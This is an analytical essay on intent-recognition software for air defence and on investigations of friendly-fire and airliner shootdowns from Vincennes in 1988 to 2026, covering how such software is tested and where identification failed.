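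Bayizere did compare the neural network with a simple method. Using eight basic statistics about each 30-second window, the simple method identified the simulated intent 90% of the time, only five percentage points below the network. With the same statistics for complete flights, it was up to 100% accurate. The simulated intents were easy to separate because Bayizere had written them as distinct patterns of flight. Bayizere checked the harmless flights against 600 real aircraft tracks but had no real attacks to check the others against.

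The neural network did have a clear advantage when Bayizere added noise to the observations, which suggests that it had learned patterns that hold up better than the simple statistics. But the attack pattern appears only in the last five to eight seconds of the window, when the drone stops changing direction and begins to dive. At the assumed speed of 30 metres a second, the drone covers 150 to 240 metres in that time. The system is intended to warn operators 30 seconds ahead, when the drone is still 900 metres away.

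The revised version of the paper also shows how results can change when someone builds and tests a design. The original reported an error of 6.8 metres in predicting a drone's position 30 seconds ahead, but the error in the completed system was 91.5 metres. The original also reported 96.1% detection accuracy with all sensors combined. Bayizere now says no such figure is possible, because the radio, sound and image data came from unrelated recordings.

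In testing, Bayizere also found and fixed a fault in the fusion step. Each detector gave a confidence score for its answer, but the program treated that score as confidence that a drone was present. Three high-confidence answers of "no drone" therefore produced a threat score of 0.68, high enough in the system's alert table to call for immediate response units. Measuring each detector's accuracy separately would not have revealed the fault.

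Nam and colleagues address a narrower question. They assume that the weapon is attacking and try to predict where it will land. Their program simulates many possible flights from the weapon's current position and discards those that cannot reach a given target. It then uses a form of inverse planning to estimate which of the remaining targets best fits the weapon's movements. The defender assigns each target a value, on the assumption that a rational attacker prefers the most valuable.

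Unlike a planner with a fixed "rationality parameter", this program estimates from the flight itself how closely the weapon is following the model, so it can allow for an attacker that does not behave as expected. But the team accepts that the attacker's true intent is "not directly observable" and treats the defender's list of values as a reasonable substitute. That list could be misleading if the attacker has different priorities.

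### The developers' case

Developers have good reason to use simulations, because real attacks are rare, recordings of them are usually secret, and staging thousands of attacks on a warship to train a program is impractical. Bhutia and colleagues note that earlier studies give no details of how their simulations worked. They published the limits they set for each type of aircraft, which allows others to find problems such as the slow airliners.

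Their stronger reply is that labelling tracks by conduct is not a mistake if hostile intent means a pattern of conduct, as it does on one reading of the US rules. A combat pilot wants to know when another aircraft is moving into a firing position, and the three rules describe that situation well. The pilot can supply the rest of the context. The label "hostile" may be useful as a warning to look again, even if the other pilot turns out to have been only curious.

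This works for a warning in a fight between two air forces, but not for a decision to fire on an unknown aircraft in peacetime, because closing on someone and pointing at them is not by itself a threat of imminent force. The program also lacks most of the facts a commander must weigh. Of the six cues the navy's officers relied on most, it uses only altitude.

The obvious remedy is to give the software more context. *Integrated Sensing and Communication for Low-Altitude Security* (2026) proposes using mobile-phone base stations as sensors and combining their signals with maps of sensitive sites and airspace. Software would then detect behaviour such as loitering and estimate the probability that a drone is straying, snooping or making a malicious intrusion. This would give the software more of the information that officers use. The combined data could show that a drone is circling a power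 station, for example, but not whether its operator is inspecting the power lines.

Other developers do not try to infer a drone's purpose. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Huang and Kashima, 2026) presents a method for estimating the risk that a drone will enter a no-fly zone, intentionally or not. The method accounts for possible tampering with the measurements and distinguishes a brief risk from a sustained or repeated one. Engineers can check such a forecast against what the drone later did, and it may be all a guard needs to decide whether to send someone to look.

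### What a convincing test would contain

A better test would take its labels from something other than the track. For harmless flights this is fairly easy, because air forces can record ordinary traffic and compare it with flight plans. For attacks, organisers could run exercises in which pilots receive secret orders to simulate an attack, inspect the ship, follow an airliner's route with a failed radio, or disguise an attack as an airliner's flight. The orders would show what each pilot meant to do, at least within the exercise. A pretend attacker may not fly exactly like a real one, but such a test would be much closer to the real problem than one that takes its labels from a rule about angles.

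The test would need far more harmless flights than attacks. Testers would need about 30,000 harmless flights without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a program wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000. Bhutia and colleagues probably had about 100 airliners in their test set. Even a perfect score on those would show only that the false alarm rate for such airliners was below about 3%.

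The test data should come from flights, and preferably locations, that are new to the program. The windows that Kaza and colleagues used overlap by 90%, so if testers put neighbouring windows from one flight in both the training and the test data, the program would be tested on almost the same readings it had learned from. Location matters too. When Bayizere changed the geometry of the protected site, accuracy fell to 69% with the original measurements but stayed at 90% with measurements that did not depend on scale. This encouraging result shows that careful design can overcome at least one kind of unfamiliarity.

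Testers should give the same tracks to the neural network, to simple methods and to experienced officers. If a speed threshold does nearly as well as the neural network, the test is too easy. If officers with IFF, intelligence reports and a map do much better than a program without them, developers know which information to add. Testers should report missed attacks and false alarms separately, measured when a crew would have to decide rather than at the end of the flight. They should also report whether aircraft given an 80% probability of attack turn out to be attackers about 80% of the time.

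Secrecy makes all this harder but not impossible. A government laboratory could hold the recordings, run each developer's program on them and publish only the error rates.

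## Aircraft shot down because their identity was missing or wrong

Until someone runs such tests, the best evidence about real decisions to fire comes from investigations of shootdowns. These investigations cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot give an error rate for people or software. But they show what the people who fired believed, and sometimes who had the facts they lacked.

In the main cases since 2003, people made most of the decisions to fire. The software classified tracks using fixed rules or displayed data from other systems, so none of these shootdowns shows how a modern AI system would perform.

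In four of these cases, the defenders mistook an aircraft for a missile. As a result, they saw no pilot whose intent they had to judge.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A US Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not answer an IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

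The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check before the engines started, but the RAF's board of inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The board thought the power supply had probably failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, although a power failure might have stopped the aircraft from replying in that mode too.

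Patriot's software identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado with a failed transponder met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), so every Iraqi anti-radiation missile that a Patriot reported would have been a false alarm.

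Replacing the software's worldwide list of threats with a list for Iraq would therefore have helped, without making the software more advanced. Waiting might also have helped, because the board believed the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its crews to engage early, which made sense against a real missile because the crew would have had little time to reconsider.

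The American and British inquiries gave different weight to the transponder. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the transponder's failure and found no negligence by the battery's crew. The RAF's board listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors. The British explanation is more convincing, because battery crews have to expect some broken transponders among thousands of friendly flights.

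The board also thought that a wider air picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. But a connection to a command centre does not always prevent misidentification. Eleven days later, in the second shootdown, Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet returning to its carrier, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken it for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

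The three teams' agreement was weak evidence if they were all relying on the same radars and software. A reporter embedded with a Patriot unit described screens that showed ballistic missiles where there was nothing, or where there was an American aircraft. In an article from The Register preserved by the AI Incident Database, he recalled a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting at the crew not to shoot. The technician evidently knew something about the track that the crew could not see.

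The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the problem properly. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the air force's radar aircraft did not reliably share their tracks or identify which tracks belonged to the same object. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

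### Two airliners

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, a Boeing 777, at 33,000 feet over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. A Dutch-led criminal investigation concluded that the launcher came from a Russian army brigade and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies involvement. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in the attack. The judges thought the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft. Investigators have not publicly identified who fired, so what the crew saw and how long it took to decide remain unknown.

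A Buk launcher has its own radar, which shows where a target is and how it moves. Its IFF recognises only friendly military aircraft, so it cannot tell an airliner from an enemy transport, as neither answers it. A complete Buk battery adds a search radar and a command vehicle with a wider air picture, but investigators found traces of only a single launcher. The airliner was broadcasting its identity on a civil route, and about 160 airliners crossed eastern Ukraine that day. A cheap receiver and a simple program to match these broadcasts with the radar tracks could have warned a crew that wanted to check for airliners.

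Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq. Iranian air defence crews were expecting American cruise missiles in return. Iran's accident investigators reported that one crew had moved its Tor launcher, a vehicle with a radar and short-range missiles, and had not realigned it with north, so directions on its display were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was climbing out from the airport, south-east of the launcher, but appeared to be approaching from the south-west.

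The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. Less than a minute later he fired without the permission his orders required, and again about half a minute after that. All 176 people aboard died. A general in the Revolutionary Guards, the force that operated the launcher, said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

The misalignment can't explain the whole mistake, because it would change the direction an object seemed to come from but not its height or speed. The Boeing 737 was climbing through about 8,000 feet, while a cruise missile normally stays low. A Canadian team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence of a planned attack, but it held both the operator and senior Iranian officials responsible and criticised Iran for withholding evidence.

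Unlike the Buk crew, the Tor operator belonged to a force that had the airliner's correct identity. According to the Iranian investigators, civil controllers had cleared the flight with the military before it left. Software could have found the alignment error by comparing the launcher's tracks with another radar's or with airliners' broadcast positions, because every aircraft would have been off by the same angle. A more sophisticated classifier that relied on the launcher's own radar would still have put the airliner in the wrong part of the sky.

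### USS Gettysburg

The best-documented recent case is from the Red Sea. At 23:25 UTC on 21 December 2024 (early on 22 December local time), the cruiser USS Gettysburg began firing at F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew ejected, and another narrowly missed a second jet. The US Navy published its findings a year later, with many passages blacked out, along with a short summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

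Gettysburg is an Aegis ship and was in charge of air defence for the strike group, so it should have had one of the best air pictures in the fleet. It had joined the Truman in the Red Sea only on 18 December, and the two ships had operated together on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports, citing the investigation, that Gettysburg's crew had also taken no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen that the Truman launched that evening.

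The Houthis, the Yemeni movement targeted by these strikes, retaliated sooner than the Americans expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. The captain of Gettysburg told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he called his superiors to object, according to Air Force Times.

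Almost every means of recognising a returning jet had some fault that night. Link 16, the data link in the table, carries automatic messages with each aircraft's position and identity.

| Means of identification | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | Faults for weeks, including out-of-date replies on the display; not working properly at the time of the shots |
| Link 16 | Repeated failures over several days, including about three hours earlier that evening |
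| The ship's main radar | Coverage reduced for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
| The radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its own radar |
| Radio | Some messages unacknowledged, and conflicting information from the carrier and the cruiser |
| The air defence plan | Not fully approved, and not sent to every unit |

These faults were more dangerous because the people on watch did not know about all of them. A new team had taken over in the ship's combat centre while the jets were returning, and nobody had told them that the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". Crew members also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, an unknown object heading for the carrier would almost certainly have been an attacker, and they mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise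 missiles.

The direction of flight could not reveal the mistake, since a jet coming in to land also flies towards the carrier. The missing IFF reply seemed to support the mistaken identification. How much a missing reply should count depends on how well the equipment is working. In an invented example, there is one missile for every five friendly jets among such tracks. If working IFF gets a reply from 98% of friendly jets and never from a missile, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of a missile, and the probability of a missile is 91%. If faulty IFF gets a reply from only half of the friendly jets, the ratio is 2 and the probability is 29%, although the screen looks the same.

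#### The captain's decision

The captain, not Aegis, decided to engage, and investigators found his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged the decision against all the information available to him, which is a stricter test than judging it against only what he was aware of. The ship had "multiple data points" that indicated friendly aircraft.

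Investigators found that watch teams across the strike group also had the information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not challenge the decision forcefully enough, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). The group had time to act before the seconds in which the captain chose to fire, because it had known for hours that its own jets would be coming back and for weeks that its IFF was unreliable.

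Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more specific account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay published before the investigation. He wrote that one operator on Gettysburg had received a valid IFF reply from the jet. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, lost the track, and labelled it an incoming missile when the radar found it again. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

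Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his details call for more caution than the navy's findings. They fit the official conclusion that the correct identity was available but the people who had it failed to make themselves heard. If he is right about the track, the ship had a confirmed identity for the aircraft at one point and lost it when the radar picked up the same aircraft again as a new object.

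#### Almost five minutes

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer became the first person on the carrier to notice something seriously wrong, on seeing friendly markings on a track that the group had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of possible friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain, who oversaw the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire, hold fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes.

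The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so most of this five-minute delay followed the second shot. An immediate order could still have helped the second jet. Its crew had watched the first missile explode and was about to eject when the motor of the missile chasing them burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Investigators found that the admiral should have stepped in to stop the second shot. Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. No order from the carrier protected that crew during the delay.

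#### Repairing the software

Navy officials said that the software problem between Aegis and IFF affected ships across the fleet, not only Gettysburg, and that they had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing deficiencies in Aegis. Eyer had described a similar fault, in which the program that feeds identity information to the crew sometimes delayed IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages and reports on radar emissions. A delay in all three would be especially harmful, because each is meant to be a check on the others. He also wrote that the navy had delivered the program without telling the ship's crew about its faults.

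Better software would very probably have helped here, and most of it would have needed only ordinary engineering. A display could mark an IFF reply as out of date, or warn each new watch team that the equipment was failing. A program could compare the number of jets that took off with the number that had landed, and flag the error if someone assumed all were back. But an advanced classifier that received the same delayed messages would have had the same gap in its evidence. It might even have reported more confidence than the crew had, if its developers had trained it on data from ships with working IFF.

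The investigators thought the captain could have understood and reduced the risks from both the faulty equipment and the poorly trained watch teams. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), they also criticised crew members for relying too much on the ship's technology. The vice admiral in charge of US naval forces in Europe and Africa wrote that he had failed to assess how these risks added up. The navy has started 15 training initiatives, which suggests it does not expect the software repairs to be enough.

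### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Two shootdowns in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 are much harder to judge, because little information about them is public. Just after 7 a.m. on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

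That phrase could refer to a missile battery or a fighter. Within two days, people familiar with the case told reporters that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had probably shot down the US F-15s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relayed the report but could not confirm it. Central Command declined to comment on the fighter's role while the investigation continued.

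Nobody had established publicly whether the F-15s' IFF was on, what the Kuwaiti side saw, or how long it had to decide. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. The pilot said a fighter should first query an unknown aircraft by IFF and, if it gets no friendly reply, go and look at it. In the pilot's view, even a switched-off transponder would not have justified the attack, because merely flying does not show hostile intent. But Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

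If the accounts that an F/A-18 fired are correct, better identification software on a ground battery would have made no difference. A shared air picture in the F/A-18's cockpit might have helped if it included the American jets. If a ground battery fired instead, better software on the battery could have helped, while the shared picture in the cockpit might not have.

The latest case is an American F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. Two days later, Central Command said in a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the full investigation is still under way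 and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly.

Iran's military had already said that another F-16 fired by mistake, and the Iranian news agency Mehr withdrew its claim that Iran was responsible, as Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports. Central Command has confirmed that the other aircraft was American but has not confirmed its type.

"Incorrect targeting" could mean that someone mistook the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft, or that a crew fired at a correctly identified drone but the missile followed the F-16 instead. Identification software might have prevented the first mistake but not the second. Until investigators publish more, the case shows little more than that friendly fire still happens in 2026.

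### Who had the right information

The shootdowns differ in whether the force that fired already had the facts that would have stopped it.

| Aircraft | Was the right information elsewhere in the force? | Why it did not stop the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably, in the wider air picture | The battery had no direct link to its headquarters |
| F/A-18 Hornet, 2003 | Not established | The command centre made the same mistake as the batteries |
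| MH17, 2014 | No evidence that it was | The launcher apparently operated alone, and its IFF could not recognise airliners |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Yes, the military had cleared the flight | The operator's message failed, and he fired without permission |
| F/A-18F Super Hornet, 2024 | Yes, on the cruiser and across the strike group | Equipment faults, and warnings that nobody pressed hard enough |
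| Three F-15Es, March 2026 | Not public | Not public |
| F-16, December 2026 | Not public | Not public |

To identify the Tornado, flight 752 and the Super Hornet correctly, a machine would have needed a connection to whoever knew what they were, rather than subtle inferences from their flight paths. A working encrypted IFF would have provided that connection for the Tornado. Some of the decisive facts about flight 752 were in its flight clearance, and some of those about the Super Hornet were in what people on other ships were saying.

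Such facts can look more useful in hindsight than they were at the time. Investigators know which message was right, but a crew under attack hears many messages, and some of them are wrong. If a real cruise missile had been approaching the Truman, an officer who insisted that it was friendly could have caused deaths. This is a fair defence of an individual operator, but a weaker one of the Gettysburg watch as a whole, because the group had several independent signs of a friendly jet and only needed to compare them.

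Software is good at comparing reports. It can check every track against every flight clearance and keep a broken transponder on record when the watch changes. But sharing reports also spreads mistakes. In 2003, three teams looked at the Hornet and it was still shot down, and a track labelled as a missile on Gettysburg also appeared on the carrier's displays. A program that combines reports therefore has to record where each one came from.

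A wrong identity can also lead to more than one shot. Gettysburg fired at two jets, and the Tor operator fired twice at the same airliner. In Kuwait, one pilot may have brought down three aircraft. Firing again involves little new judgment if the decision rests on the same false belief. The danger is greater with machines, because engineers may install the same error in every launcher, as they did with Patriot's worldwide missile criteria.

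These cases are a much stronger argument for better identity data than for intent-recognition software. If the Patriot crew had known its target was a Tornado, and the Tor operator had known his was a departing airliner, neither would have needed to judge the pilot's intent.

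## Whether human operators supply the missing judgment

Human operators can misread accurate data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar had shown the aircraft climbing steadily, but the crew told the captain that a fighter was descending towards them.

The main source is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the radar data and what most operators did at their consoles, so his team could compare the crew's memories with the record.

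### The seven minutes of the flight

Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking ships in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy escorted tankers. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, American captains received clearer authority to fire first. By July 1988 Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and US forces expected an attack around the 4 July holiday.

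That morning an Iranian gunboat fired near a helicopter from Vincennes. Cox (2018), the head of the navy's history command, writes in *The Fog of War* that the burst was probably only a warning. Vincennes went after the gunboats, entered Iranian waters and opened fire at 06:43 UTC.

The airliner took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" because local orders required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule but did not find it, which Cox blames on the late departure, a time-zone difference and the darkness of the ship's combat centre.

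At about 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a military IFF code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had pointed his IFF equipment at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather was carrying signals unusually far. The airliner sent only a civil code, which the ship's main system recorded correctly. But the supervisor announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screens.

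At about the same time, one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and equipment off the desks. The captain, Will Rogers, was concentrating on the gunboats. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it.

Rogers had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited because his crew had detected no signals from a fighter's radar. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed aircraft data to the ship's senior officers, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05.

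| Time (UTC) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded height and speed | What crew members reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, 334 knots | An F-14 |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Height falling |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | 7,700 or 7,800 feet, 450 knots |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |
| 06:54:43, missile hits | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | 7,000 feet |

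The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet on the way down, but only about half a minute after the first missile hit it. The investigators think one operator remembered this height from the fall.

### The unanswered warnings

Vincennes broadcast nine or ten warnings (the two accounts differ). Most went out on a military distress frequency, and the navy had briefed crews not to expect airliners to answer on it. The others used the international distress frequency but identified the aircraft only by details such as its course, speed and height, so a pilot could not easily tell whom they were for. The investigators thought the airliner's pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to be listening. The ship could not quickly call the controllers because its one suitable radio was set to the distress frequency and could take an hour to retune.

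That morning Vincennes had also challenged an Iranian military patrol aircraft, which answered and promised to stay away. The airliner did not reply, and the crew wrongly took its silence as a sign that it was military.

### The judgment on USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, ordered a missile radar to lock on to it and saw no reaction. A fighter's crew would probably have noticed the lock. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner because of the lack of reaction, the steady climb and the absence of fighter signals.

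The official findings are less definite. According to them, Carlson judged the aircraft not to be a threat, partly because its path would not bring it close enough to his ship and partly because of what he knew about the F-14's ability to attack ships. Both reasons would apply even to a real F-14. Two of his crew did identify it as a regular airline flight. One recalled that they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, but that officer did not remember hearing it. Carlson did not pass his assessment to Vincennes.

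### Two explanations for the false descent

After the hearings, a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist examined why the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the coordinator was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted new data to fit that belief. His own console showed the aircraft climbing. Witnesses said he ended up yelling, and he testified that he used every gap on the circuit to repeat his reports, in case the gunboats distracted the senior officers.

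Stress may explain one man's mistake, but not why several people remembered similar wrong numbers. They may have picked up the numbers from one another. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found it unclear whether they had reached their conclusions independently.

Rogers offered another explanation, which Cox presents as fact. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474, while Sides reported it as 4131. The computers matched the two tracks to the same aircraft and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship's data link reused 4474 for an American jet more than 100 miles away. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet.

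The tapes partly support this. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, which are close to that figure and well above the airliner's 360 to 385. For *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the crew's memories with the recorded data statistically and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that the crew had failed to distinguish two aircraft and that stress mattered less than the official inquiry thought. A later article, *The Vicennes incident*, also examines the track-number explanation, but it uses data from the same investigation and so is not an independent check.

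The timing is harder to reconcile. Track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it. By about 06:53:45 it was gone, and Rogers was still getting correct information about the airliner's height. The false reports that mattered most came in the next 20 seconds, so they could not have been fresh readings of 4474. The coordinator also remembered that the airliner's number had changed well before then.

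Fogarty's team rejected the idea of a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But Rogers's explanation depends on someone using the old number, so this finding does not rule it out. The tapes cannot show whether anyone did, because the system did not record what Rogers and his two senior advisers did at their consoles.

The Fogarty report also mentions a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out distances and his listeners took them for heights. The coordinator remembered giving a report at each mile from 11 miles inwards. Heard as thousands of feet, "eleven, ten, nine" would sound like a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate attributed to him. But misheard distances would not explain the speed of 450 knots.

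The most plausible account combines these errors. Someone may have read the speed of the wrong aircraft, the coordinator may have confused distance with height, and people who expected an attack did not question either mistake. This account does not explain the F-14 label, which came earlier and from a different mistake.

### How much the false reports mattered

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. He criticised Rogers's air-warfare adviser for passing it on without checking the console in front of him. The large screens could not show height, so Rogers depended on others to report it. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and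 Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

Rogers gave 16 considerations behind his decision. Three were false: that the aircraft was transmitting a military code, that it was descending, and that it was manoeuvring to attack. Most of the others were true but fitted an airliner just as well. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship because the ship was almost under the centre of the airway. It was lower than most airliners because it had just taken off. It gave off no fighter radar signals, which Rogers discounted because an F-14 can fly with its radar off. Each of these facts had a likelihood ratio near 1, so even a long list of them should have barely changed the probability of an attack.

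Crowe is probably right that correcting the height alone might not have saved the airliner. The crew began by labelling the aircraft as presumed hostile, then looked for evidence that it was not. The airliner had little chance to provide that evidence because its pilots were not listening. Crist later ordered a change to the instruction behind the label.

### What a rule on climb and speed would have decided

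Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. A simple program could have applied the rule that an aircraft climbing steadily at less than 400 knots is not attacking.

According to US Department of Defense figures, an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots. An Iranian F-14 flew at about 250 knots while climbing to its patrol area, 350 to 400 on patrol and 500 to 550 when intercepting another aircraft. At 383 knots, the airliner was slightly fast for a climbing Airbus and well within the F-14's patrol speeds, so speed alone would not have shown which aircraft it was. The steady climb was the better clue, and the rule would have correctly classified the flight as "not attacking" without identifying it as an airliner.

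Vincennes already had some automatic rules. One labelled a track as an enemy only if it was above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, so the rule did not apply to the airliner. Two others were meant to alert operators when any approaching aircraft reached certain distances. The airliner passed through those distances, but the tapes record no such alert during the engagement, and the investigators did not explain its absence.

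The rule on climb and speed would miss an attacker that had just taken off, because fighters climb too, and any pilot who knew the rule could defeat it by climbing. Crowe pointed out that the aircraft could still have attacked the ship from 13,000 feet and nine miles away. Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, although nobody had confirmed that its F-14s could carry them. American orders in the Gulf also included a warning that a suicide aircraft might behave normally until it attacked, and Iraqi aircraft had followed civil airways on missions against ships.

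The reverse rule, that a fast descent means an attack, would be worse. Every airliner landing at Dubai descends over or near the Gulf. In June 1988 USS Halyburton challenged an aircraft landing there. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner. The Tornado that a Patriot battery destroyed in 2003 was also descending to land.

A rule that is too crude for deciding whether to fire can still be used to check what people report. If someone says that an aircraft is descending while the radar shows it climbing, a program can display the contradiction. Crowe recommended something similar, putting the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. Such a check would counter a false report of descent, like the one made aboard Vincennes, without requiring the software to judge anyone's intent.

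### Control in name only

Bode and Watts argue that human control has become nominal in some decisions to fire. They base this on their catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a closer study of four that shot down civil or friendly aircraft, including the one on Vincennes. As designers gave more tasks to machines, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Operators now have little to do most of the time, but in an emergency they must quickly judge the output of a system too complex to follow. Bode and Watts call these roles "minimal but impossibly complex". They also argue that armed forces have come to treat this arrangement as normal without openly deciding that it was acceptable.

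They set three conditions for real control:

- Operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is known to fail.
- They understand the situation around the particular target well enough.
- They are able to question the system's conclusions instead of trusting it too much.

Operators must also be able to stop an attack. Bode and Watts consider thorough training necessary but not enough to solve the problem.

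The Vincennes crew failed to meet the first condition when the supervisor did not allow for where his IFF equipment was pointing, and the second when nobody connected the late airliner with the track. The third condition fits less well, because the computer's data were right and the officers trusted their colleagues too much. An operator could satisfy its wording by questioning every machine output and still make the same mistake by accepting whatever a shipmate shouts.

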